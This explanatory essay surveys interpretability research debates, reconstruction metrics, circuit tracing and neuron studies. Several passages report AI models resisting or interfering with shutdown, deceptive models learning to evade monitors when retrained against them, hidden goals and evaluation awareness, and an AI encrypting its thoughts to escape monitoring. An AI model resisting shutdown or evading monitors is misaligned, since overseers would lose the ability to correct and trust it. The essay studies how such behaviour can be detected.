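None of this rules out using features as warning signs. Segerie thought some people should keep working on interpretability, and he saw promise in finding the part of a model that represents its goal and changing it. But he thought the field attracted too many newcomers. Fourteen of the 16 projects at the end of one 2023 training course were about interpretability, and he would have preferred more of those people to work on governance, adversarial testing and monitoring models' written reasoning. He also argued that funds were too scarce to support understanding for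 its own sake.

One commenter objected that Segerie was asking for a justification that basic science can rarely give, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people knew what it was. Segerie answered that this argument would justify any research. The commenter still agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

### Casper's engineering test

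Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, proposed a way to judge the work without waiting decades. In a series of posts that Segerie drew on heavily, he argued that interpretability tools should be tested on practical engineering problems against whatever other methods engineers could use. He thought the field too often studied toy models, showcased its best examples and relied on human work that wouldn't scale. By his standard, researchers shouldn't get extra credit for looking inside the model if a simpler method solves the problem.

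Casper did find some work impressive. In one project, researchers studied a network that generates pictures of churches, often with trees beside them. They found the units most responsible for the trees and switched them off, and the trees disappeared. This is a fair test because anyone can see whether it worked. But the researchers could start by circling the trees in the pictures, as Segerie pointed out, whereas a developer looking for hidden deception has nothing comparable to mark.

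Another example shows how misleading an easy test can be. Researchers at Redwood Research tried to build a classifier that almost never missed a description of someone being injured. They had people attack it with the help of a tool that highlighted influential words, then trained it on the failures. On ordinary examples, the share of injuries it missed fell more than 800-fold, from 2.5 per cent to 0.003 per cent. But attackers using the tool needed only about twice as long to find a new failure, 26 minutes on average compared with 13 before.

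Casper also observed in early 2023 that no interpretability technique was publicly known to be in use in leading commercial models. That criticism is weaker now that OpenAI has brought in Goodfire to help monitor and debug its training runs, though demand for the tools doesn't show that they work better than the alternatives. Casper has stayed in the field he criticised, and co-wrote a 2025 review of its open problems with Sharkey and others.

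Potts comes close to accepting Casper's standard. He thinks engineers need theory, just as structural engineers need models of how wind behaves. But he wants interpretability researchers to work on problems that people care about and to produce more practical successes. In August 2025 he conceded that he had no success story in safety. As far as the public knew, OpenAI had found and fixed ChatGPT's extravagant flattery without examining any circuits. He wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on a huge amount of adversarial testing. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

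## Complete understanding or partial understanding

People who want interpretability funded also disagree about what the research should aim for. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. Four days later Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published a defence of that aim, and a year after that Anthropic's team moved away from the aim too. The dispute is friendly. Gao thanks Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey for comments on a draft, and Nanda's team says it would welcome any method, however complicated, that verifiably works.

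### Why Google DeepMind's team changed its aim

The team changed course partly because models had become more interesting to study. Before 2025, researchers had speculated about evaluation awareness but had rarely seen it. By the end of that year, they could study it in a commercial model. They had also learned to train a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, into a model so that they could check their findings against a known answer. They call these models "model organisms," a term from biology.

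Nanda and colleagues were also disappointed, and write that complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach. One obstacle they list is self-repair, which Lieberum and colleagues suspected in Chinchilla. When researchers disable one component, others compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled component was doing. Another obstacle is that reasoning models write thousands of words, picking each one partly at random after reading what they have already written. Researchers can study the choice of one word as a single calculation, but if they change an early sentence, everything after it may come out differently, which makes it hard to tell what the change did. Some people build networks that are easier to interpret from the start, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for frontier models.

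The team now thinks a network contains some clear structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It thinks the field's successes came from the clear structure, and it is willing to leave the rest unexplained, or to put limits on how much the rest can matter. That is reasonable for many purposes, but it doesn't resolve Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about rare cases, because the team doesn't describe a way to set those limits.

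Much of the team's concern with measurement comes from its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 working on them, hoping they would make any activation readable, and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much the improvement mattered.

A common score of this kind, called loss recovered, shows the difficulty. It starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word fragment. Researchers replace one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and compare the result with what happens when they set those activations to zero:

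loss recovered = (zeroed loss − reconstructed loss) / (zeroed loss − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and that it rises to 2.3 when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations and to 12 when those activations are set to zero. The autoencoder's score is then 9.7/10, or 97 per cent. But zeroing damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually left a model predicting no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In the same discussion, Gao agreed that the usual comparison gives misleadingly high scores, and Nanda thought researchers didn't know how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality.

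The team learned more once it tested autoencoders on practical tasks. It predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Other researchers found an exception in detecting personal information, but even there the ordinary probe did better when all the data was in English. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features active only when a model can recall facts about the person or place in question. The team concluded that autoencoders were useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

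### Goals, proxy tasks and simple methods

Under the pragmatic programme, a focused project starts with an account of how the work could help make very capable AI safe. The researchers use this account to choose a goal for future systems, which the team calls a North Star, and then a proxy task to try on today's models. A proxy is good if success at it would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

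Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, worked this way. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that developers can't remove, such as hints from which a capable model can tell it is in training. Casademunt and Juang wanted to stop a model from learning such a cue. For the proxy task, they used data with a cue in every example and didn't allow themselves to change the data. After several ideas failed, they found the directions in the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concepts and removed them during training. They could clearly tell when they had succeeded, because a model that has learned the cue behaves differently from one that hasn't.

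A proxy task can also test an explanation. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model backtracks over its work. Venhoff and Arcuschin guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at selecting when to do it. They had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They thought of this test only after exploring for a while. Nanda and colleagues allow for such exploration, but recommend setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and dropping the idea if it hasn't led to a testable prediction by then.

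Researchers can do well on a proxy task without making progress on the real problem. A lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss every strategic lie. The team sees a related weakness in an exercise it admires, in which researchers searched for a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. Some of the successful solutions amounted to a clever text search, because the researchers had data that included the suspicious training documents. People investigating a real model couldn't count on having those documents.

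The team also wants researchers to try simple methods first, such as reading the chain of thought, changing the prompt or fitting a probe, even if they chose the problem because they expected simple methods to fail. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, reduced evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. Nanda's team no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than testing it from outside. It used no internal tools to investigate the model that interfered with its own shutdown. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after the clarified instruction that had stopped Google's model from interfering. Nanda's team could only guess why, because it had no access to those models' internals.

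One commenter doubted that tests on today's models show which methods will keep working. Researchers can get a secret out of a model by writing the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting the model continue. This works well now, perhaps because models haven't been trained to expect it. A more capable model might recognise the trick, so the best method today could be among the worst later. The commenter wanted to train a model to expect the trick and then compare the methods again. The programme's defender replied that such artificial models are useful for testing a specific prediction, but that researchers who want to discover something new should study real ones. Both points seem right, and they suggest that a set of proxy tasks should include some in which the model has learned to resist the method being tested.

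### Where the next researcher should go

In a companion post, the team described what it hopes this work will achieve. In its example, a frontier model puts a security hole into important monitoring code, and the developers need to know whether the model was scheming, in which case they would sound the alarm, or confused, in which case they would correct an ordinary fault. The team thinks interpretability is well suited to gathering evidence about a single incident but poorly suited to proving that a model is safe in general. It also hopes to supply monitors that take little compute and to show other safety researchers what their training methods have changed inside a model.

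The team claims only that one more researcher would probably do more good by working on proxy tasks with modern models than by pursuing complete reverse engineering, and it wants some people to continue with the latter. It expects curiosity-driven science to attract too many people anyway, because researchers enjoy it. The team says it finds it hard to tell whether reverse engineering is really overcrowded. The shallow review's headcounts give some support to the claim that it is, because they list about three times as many people under *Reverse engineering* as under *Other interpretability*, the entry that mentions pragmatic work. But neither entry counts people by what they are trying to achieve.

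Another commenter worried about discoveries that nobody could have planned, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. It responds that people can also spend months on an idea that leads nowhere, and that the hard part is knowing which ideas to persist with.

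Which side is right depends on how rare big discoveries are. Suppose a project with a proxy task reliably produces one unit of value, while one exploratory project in 100 produces 200 units and the rest produce nothing. An exploratory project is then worth two units on average, twice as much as the safer one. If the big discovery comes only once in 400 projects, the average falls to half a unit. A field of a few hundred people could hardly tell those two rates apart from its own record.

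The commenter also distrusted piecemeal improvement in general, because work without a principled basis could easily do harm. Another participant answered that the vast majority of progress is piecemeal, and that monitoring chains of thought, for example, might prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could know that in advance.

### Gao's case for complete understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues for trying to fully understand how neural networks work, which is a personal view and not OpenAI's. Gao first compares this to debugging software. A programmer can add print statements and guess at the cause of a bug from a few clues. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect its state, which often reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed making. Gao expects full understanding to help in the same way when two explanations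 predict the same outward behaviour, as they may when a model could be scheming.

The comparison shows why understanding would be valuable, but it is less useful for working out how to get it. A debugger is useful because a person named the program's variables, but nobody has named the numbers in a network.

Gao's second argument is that understanding lasts. People who fix broken software by changing settings until it works have no idea when it will break again. Developers who know why an alignment method works have a better idea of which changes would undermine it. Gao says many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

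Nanda's team doubts that anyone can easily tell which knowledge will carry over to very different systems. It suggested focusing on topics that had stayed relevant for years, such as superposition. Ten months later, Cammarata challenged superposition. If he is even partly right, basic theories of how networks work can also go out of date. But his conclusion helps Gao in another way, because networks with mostly readable neurons should be easier to understand completely.

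Gao thinks researchers can measure their progress toward full understanding surprisingly well, even though the goal is distant, and describes two kinds of test. In one, somebody writes an explanation of when a feature is active. The researchers predict the feature's activations from the explanation alone, then replace the real values in the model with these predictions. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

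The other test, causal scrubbing, does something similar for circuits. Suppose the explanation is that a circuit recognises questions only by looking at the last character. If that is right, researchers could replace the circuit's activations with those from any other sentence that ends in a question mark, and the model should perform just as well. If it performs worse, the circuit was using something the explanation left out.

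Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests that researchers can devise. Gao concludes that the field isn't short of demanding tests. But researchers can't compare techniques using a test on which they all score zero, so they have to use weaker tests and move to stronger ones as their methods improve. This weakens the incentive to be rigorous, because a result that took more rigour may look no more impressive than an older one. Gao wants the field to give rigour much more credit.

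Gao's next milestone is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Gao's group trains small networks with very few connections, which have much simpler circuits than usual, and hopes that an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. The choice of such an old and small model suggests that the final goal is still far away.

Nanda's team thinks complete reverse engineering should be judged by its results on practical tasks, like any other approach, which is probably the team's sharpest disagreement with Gao. A method may succeed at a practical task without giving a true account of the model, while scores on Gao's tests could rise for years before anyone knew how high they must be to catch a deceptive model. The autoencoder work of 2024 is a reason to worry about the second problem. A funder could reasonably ask ambitious projects for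 both better scores on strict tests and an occasional correct prediction about a model's behaviour that simpler methods failed to make.

### Whether anyone could understand a whole model

A commenter on Gao's essay thought that full human understanding was unattainable. If it means that some person could answer any question about a model, the model contains far more detail than a person can hold. Looking up only the detail relevant to each question would not solve this, because to answer with certainty the person would still have to show that nothing in the rest of the network changes the answer. A weaker aim is to give answers that are uncertain but much better supported than those of pragmatic methods. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this, but self-repair makes it hard in practice, and so do negative heads, which are attention heads that push against the answer the rest of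 the circuit favours. The commenter also questioned why such a modest aim should be called ambitious.

The point about hidden interference, like the compression argument, is a stronger objection to seeking a guarantee than to explaining one incident. Gao's essay had already conceded that full understanding might be impossible, but argued that research is for making big bets with big payoffs. The commenter disliked that reasoning but still wanted most of the work to continue, because the work seemed especially likely to produce new tools and to apply to very different AI systems. So Gao and the commenter might fund mostly the same projects, even though they disagree about the goal.

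A mathematician raised another possibility, that researchers might explain a model separately on each of many kinds of input without finding one explanation that covers them all. Separate explanations would be enough for many investigations, but researchers would have to work out which one, if any, applied to a new kind of input.

Another reader defended complete understanding, arguing that partial methods may work only up to a point. Many safety methods find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which risks teaching the model to hide its faults, as Yudkowsky described. Developers can slow this down by using the signal only to choose between versions of a model. With full understanding, they might be able to correct the cause of a fault, and faults might be harder to hide.

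How much a monitor helps depends on how developers use it. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, ten are deceptive, and a monitor catches eight of them without any false alarms. If the developer discards those eight, two of the remaining 92 models are deceptive, or 2.2 per cent. If the developer instead retrains the eight until they pass, and half become honest while half learn to evade the monitor, six of the 100 models are deceptive, nearly three times the share that remains after discarding.

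One participant thought even this worry understated the problem, because a sufficiently capable AI might encrypt its thoughts and leave nothing to monitor. Nobody in the exchange showed that partial methods have already reached their limit, or that complete understanding would avoid one. The reader who raised the idea said only that complete understanding might resist concealment better. The same reader called current research promising, meaning that it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Nanda's team also wants results within about ten years, but it gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive in two to five years.

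### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved to an even shorter horizon, shifting substantially over the past year towards research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write out and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes. It also continues basic research on model cognition and generalisation (how training in one setting affects behaviour in others).

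Much of the change is a response to the growth of unwritten reasoning and to recent incidents that need explaining. The team has investigated several cybersecurity incidents, including one from cyber testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Lindsey says this work must also produce explanations the public can follow, which is a harder standard than satisfying colleagues.

Results also influenced the choice. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

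The team would like to use the remaining basic science to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. According to Lindsey, alignment training often generalises poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. To anticipate these effects, the researchers need to know how training works in situations that haven't yet gone wrong, so explaining one incident after another won't be enough.

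Lindsey's way of working already differed from Google DeepMind's in 2025. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey's group of five found objective tasks useful for checking a discovery, but not particularly helpful for making one. One project he supervised, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question of what "the Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, really is. The researchers explored for a month or two before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They asked only afterwards whether holding the model at a high value along that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. Nanda's team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if it had needed a proxy task from the beginning. But it thinks this freedom suits people with unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and that most researchers have neither.

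Anthropic's change is good evidence that complete reverse engineering was progressing too slowly for the company's immediate needs. It is weaker evidence that the goal is impossible, because a company whose models are causing incidents would probably reassign some researchers even if its long-term work were going well. The two companies' decisions weren't entirely independent, since Lindsey commented on a draft of Google DeepMind's announcement.

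The change also affects which goal an additional researcher should pursue. Google DeepMind's team made its recommendation in 2025, when it believed that most of the field wasn't taking a pragmatic approach. Now that the teams at two leading companies concentrate on nearer-term work, complete understanding may be becoming the more neglected goal.

### Dividing a fixed budget

None of these researchers says what share of a budget each kind of work should get, but a simple model shows how their disagreements affect the answer. In the model, a funder has $100 million a year to divide between near-term work with partial methods and long-term work towards complete understanding. Near-term work is worth 10 points if very capable AI arrives within five years, but only 4 if it arrives later, because some of the methods will have stopped working. Long-term work is worth nothing if very capable AI arrives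 within five years. If it arrives later, the work has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 100 points, or 10 on average.

When early and late arrival are equally likely, near-term work is worth (10 + 4)/2 = 7 points and long-term work is worth (0 + 10)/2 = 5. The funder should still fund both, because the best projects get funded first and additional money achieves less. If doubling the results takes four times the money, the best split is proportional to the squares of the two values, 49 to 25, or about $66 million for near-term work and $34 million for long-term work.

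| Assumptions | Near-term work | Complete understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Early and late arrival equally likely | $66 million | $34 million |
| 20% chance of early arrival | $30 million | $70 million |
| 80% chance of early arrival | $95 million | $5 million |
| Equally likely, but complete understanding has a 5% chance of success | $89 million | $11 million |
| Equally likely, but partial methods are worth only 1 point later | $55 million | $45 million |

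The inputs are invented, so the dollar figures matter less than how they change with the inputs. AI's arrival date changes the split most, and the chance of success also matters a good deal. A ceiling on partial methods matters less than the debate might suggest, because it affects the split only if AI arrives late.

Nanda's team would probably favour a split like those in the third and fourth rows. It wants quick feedback even if very capable AI is 20 years away, so it would presumably fund long-term work in small instalments, each tied to a testable prediction. Gao's argument fits the second or last row better, with continued funding depending on progress against stricter tests. Lindsey's update points towards a mainly near-term budget with some money reserved for basic science.

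Better measurement would help a funder choose between the rows. Researchers can learn something about the chance of achieving complete understanding by attempting it. If several years of work on small models raise the scores on strict tests above zero, the funder should become more optimistic. If the scores stay at zero, the fourth row is a better guide than the first.

The right split also depends on what others already fund. Companies have strong reasons to fund monitoring and investigating incidents, so a foundation might put more into long-term work than the table suggests, especially into research on small models, which universities can afford. Companies may fund some of that research too. Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s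 Eye*.

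## How much of a large model can be explained so far

Estimates of how much people understand about large models differ by a factor of thousands. Near the top of the range, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of one model's neuron poles have one main job. Near the bottom, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Cammarata counted neurons whose role a person could describe, while Hilton's figure covers everything that goes on inside a model. Other studies count features, prompts or grammatical tasks, so their percentages can't be compared directly either.

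### Counting features

Sparse autoencoders were the first method to find features in large numbers. The 30 million features that Amodei cited came from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model from 2024. He suspects that such a model holds a billion concepts or more. If so, the autoencoders had found at most 3 per cent of them.

Neither number in that fraction is reliable. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before they train it, so the 30 million partly reflects how much computing power they were willing to use. For one small layer of 512 neurons, researchers trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries. A larger dictionary can also split one feature into several narrower ones, which raises the count even if it finds nothing new. The billion is a guess, and nobody can count the concepts that a dictionary missed.

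A feature with a convincing label may not reflect anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia family of open language models and on versions of the same models with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so good measures should distinguish it from a trained one. In many settings, the usual quality scores and automatic explanations did not. Seven years earlier, Adebayo and colleagues had found that some saliency maps failed the same kind of check.

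### What gets lost in reconstruction

An autoencoder can score 97 per cent on loss recovered while raising a model's loss from 2.0 to 2.3. Apart from its flattering baseline, the score has the flaw of counting equal increases in loss as equally serious, whatever the starting loss. Bushnaq points out that going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because improving an already good model takes far more computing power. An autoencoder that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

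Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power used to train it, make it possible to convert the damage into training compute. A rounded version of the curve that Google DeepMind fitted in its work on Chinchilla is

loss = 1.69 + k × compute^(−0.154)

where 1.69 is the loss that would remain however much computing power developers used, and k is a constant. In the 97 per cent example, the original model is 0.31 above that floor and the damaged one is 0.61 above it. The ratio of the computing power needed to train models that good is

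(0.61 / 0.31)^(1/0.154) ≈ 81

so the damaged model predicts text about as well as one trained with an eightieth of the compute. On the same curve, a rise of 0.5 from a loss of 4.5 is equivalent to cutting the compute to about a third, while a rise of 0.5 from 2.0 is equivalent to cutting it to about a five-hundredth.

These conversions are rough. Neel Nanda, replying to Bushnaq, said it is typically quite hard to find the right scaling curve for a model, and the answer is sensitive to the choice. If the floor were 1.5 instead of 1.69, the damaged model would match one trained with a twentieth of the compute. A model with a faulty part also differs from one with less training, because the fault may add noise rather than remove knowledge. But by either calculation, the missing 3 per cent accounts for a large part of the model's performance.

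That damage comes from one autoencoder at one layer. Studying how features in different layers interact requires several autoencoders, and their errors may accumulate. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) found that methods which approximate a layer with a few active units at a time also raise the loss significantly, and proposed dividing each layer into larger specialised pieces instead.

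### Tracing one answer through Claude

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers moved from listing features to working out how they affect each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which was developed on an 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small commercial model at the time.

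The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate what the model's neurons do to their input. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, separate from those found in Claude 3 Sonnet. For a particular prompt, they replace the neurons with these features and add "error nodes" to correct the features' mistakes. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its size gives some idea of how much the features missed. They then calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer. They discard the weak connections and group similar features by hand, which leaves a diagram called an attribution graph.

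Amodei's Dallas example came out of this work. The graph suggested that Haiku first found the state and then the state's capital, rather than recalling a memorised answer, "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, and it named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave something that wasn't a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. When they put those features into the Dallas prompt and suppressed "Texas", the model answered "Sacramento".

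The swap is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, because the researchers predicted a specific wrong answer and got it. But the graph contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model also used a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and the published examples come from the successes. Even in those, they say, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's announcement for general readers also says only that the method sheds light on "a part of what happens" when Claude responds.

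When researchers don't find something in a model, it can also be hard to tell whether the model lacks it or the tool missed it. The researchers found that when Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, it often had a rhyming word such as "rabbit" active before it began the second line, and then wrote the line to fit. They found planned words in about half of the poems. Haiku may not have planned the others, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word it was planning.

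A different scoring method wouldn't necessarily help. Many of the features in a typical graph are what Lindsey and colleagues call "boring". When the model adds two numbers, for example, many features only represent that the text is about numbers or make the model more likely to output a number. Somebody could label nine-tenths of the graph correctly and still not know how the model got 95 rather than 94.

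The graphs leave out most of what attention does, because the method copies from the original model which earlier words each attention head draws on, without explaining why. In one case, Haiku worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested to reasoning that would lead to it. The graph showed this backward reasoning, but not why the model attended to the suggestion.

### Circuits made of neurons

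Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), of Transluce and Stanford, asked whether researchers needed the replacement features at all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they looked for circuits among the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using a standard test of subject-verb agreement. The model should prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

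They scored a circuit in two ways. Both start from the strength of the model's preference for the right verb, and both switch parts of the model "off" by holding them at their average values:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit on − preference with everything off) / (preference of the whole model − preference with everything off)

completeness = (preference with only the circuit off − preference with everything off) / (preference of the whole model − preference with everything off)

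A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does the job alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't do the job without it. Despite the name, lower completeness is better. Suppose the whole model prefers "are" by 5 points, and this preference falls to 1 with everything off. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If removing the circuit leaves 3, its completeness is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, which means that other parts of the model can do much of the same work. A circuit can therefore have high faithfulness and still miss a backup.

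For each kind of sentence, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find their circuits and 40 others to test them. About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, or about 0.04 per cent, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures.

Earlier researchers had concluded that neurons made poor circuits, partly because they measured the output of each block, where the neurons' contributions have already been mixed together. Using each neuron's own activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of assigning credit to neurons closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. Neurons are also part of the original model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error.

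The researchers then repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama, a different company's model, without using a transcoder. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". On most of a set of 50 similar questions, the researchers could make the model name the state instead of its capital by adjusting a single neuron.

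This account is better tested than a list of labelled features, but the simplified version contains only 9 per cent of the neurons the method identified. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

It also depends on the automatic descriptions that Transluce had published in 2024. For each neuron, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions, and another model tried to predict the neuron's activations from each one. Transluce kept the one that gave the best predictions, but it can still be incomplete. The neuron that Shone and Dunlap found adding "John" for both the Gospel and the password cracker is in the same Llama model, and its Transluce description doesn't mention John. The description was written to predict when the neuron fires, and someone relying on it would have missed what the neuron does.

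Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. So a fact can be readable even if it isn't stored in one place. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, researchers would still have to work out which neurons combine to produce an answer.

### Models trained to have simple circuits

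Gao's group at OpenAI has made circuits much smaller by training sparse networks, in which most of the weights are zero. For each simple task, the researchers then remove every part of the network that isn't needed for that task.

Gao compares the results with a well-known 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. It contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total, and leaves out the blocks of neurons. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, around 250 times fewer. A person can often understand a whole circuit in one of these sparse models in a day.

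The newer circuits also passed a somewhat harder test, though it is still weaker than causal scrubbing. To check a circuit, researchers hold the rest of the network at its average activations. In 2022 they took the averages from sentences built for the task. All of those sentences contain two names and a gift, so the averages still carry that information, and the parts outside the circuit can help with the task. OpenAI took its averages from the full range of training text, which removes most of that help.

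But the researchers trained these models from scratch to be interpretable, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of network. A small circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that GPT-2 has one too. The parts outside the selected circuits are also generally much harder to interpret, so researchers don't understand even these models as a whole. The work doesn't yet explain any of the models that people use, but Gao guesses that researchers could extend the technique to existing models, perhaps by tying a sparse model's representations to an ordinary model's on one narrow kind of text.

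### Goodfire's neuron tests

Cammarata's essay made the boldest claim about existing models. Cammarata estimates that 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The two projects studied different models with different tools and standards, so the increase from 1.7 to 90 per cent in three years is not a reliable measure of progress. Cammarata says the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many of the weaker activations the researcher examines. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, which a strict judge might call separate jobs. It also seemed to have some unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that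 it was often predicting the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding words. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch.

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues gives firmer evidence because it tests what the neurons do in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This open model is a mixture of experts, meaning it divides most of its neurons into groups, called experts, and sends each word fragment to only a few of them. The researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen at each layer. Silencing the other 92.2 per cent raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent.

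That is impressive, though 2.9 per cent may be a larger increase than it sounds. If the model's loss were 2.0, it would rise to 2.058, which on the scaling curve above is like training the model with a third of the compute. Each weak activation matters very little, but their effects add up.

The test also left untouched a shared expert that processes every word fragment. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8 per cent to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered that share to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss. The three figures for this model differ because of what the researchers counted and how they ranked the neurons.

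Mixtures of experts may also be unusually easy to explain. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that their neurons respond to fewer unrelated things than those of ordinary models, and that the difference grows as the model uses a smaller share of its experts at a time. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that much of the apparent selectivity came from how word fragments were sorted among the experts. An expert's neurons looked selective on the fragments the model sent them, but neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program did the sorting instead. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated the check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the word itself.

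In Gemma 3, inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons per word fragment rose twentyfold with model size, to about 286,000 in the largest model. To explain one word from that model, a researcher would have to account for all of them. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models. It rose only 1.4-fold in the Granite family, but the largest Granite model tested was four times the size of the smallest, compared with 100 times for Gemma.

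Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied, and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Agents could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word fragments, which is hard to do without knowing something real about the neuron.

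A judge that is right 95 per cent of the time can still be wrong about most of the passages it flags. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time both for passages that activate the neuron and for those that don't. Out of 1,000 ordinary passages, it would flag about 50 that don't activate the neuron and one that does, so about 98 per cent of the flagged passages would be false positives.

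A stricter test replaced the neuron's real activations with values predicted from the description. Silencing a neuron made the model's predictions worse, and putting in the predicted values undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage. This is close to the first test Gao recommends for judging an explanation. But it covers only one neuron's strong activations at a time, and it doesn't show what would happen if researchers replaced the activations of thousands of neurons at once. The small errors in each might cancel out, but the autoencoder results give some reason to fear that they would wreck the model.

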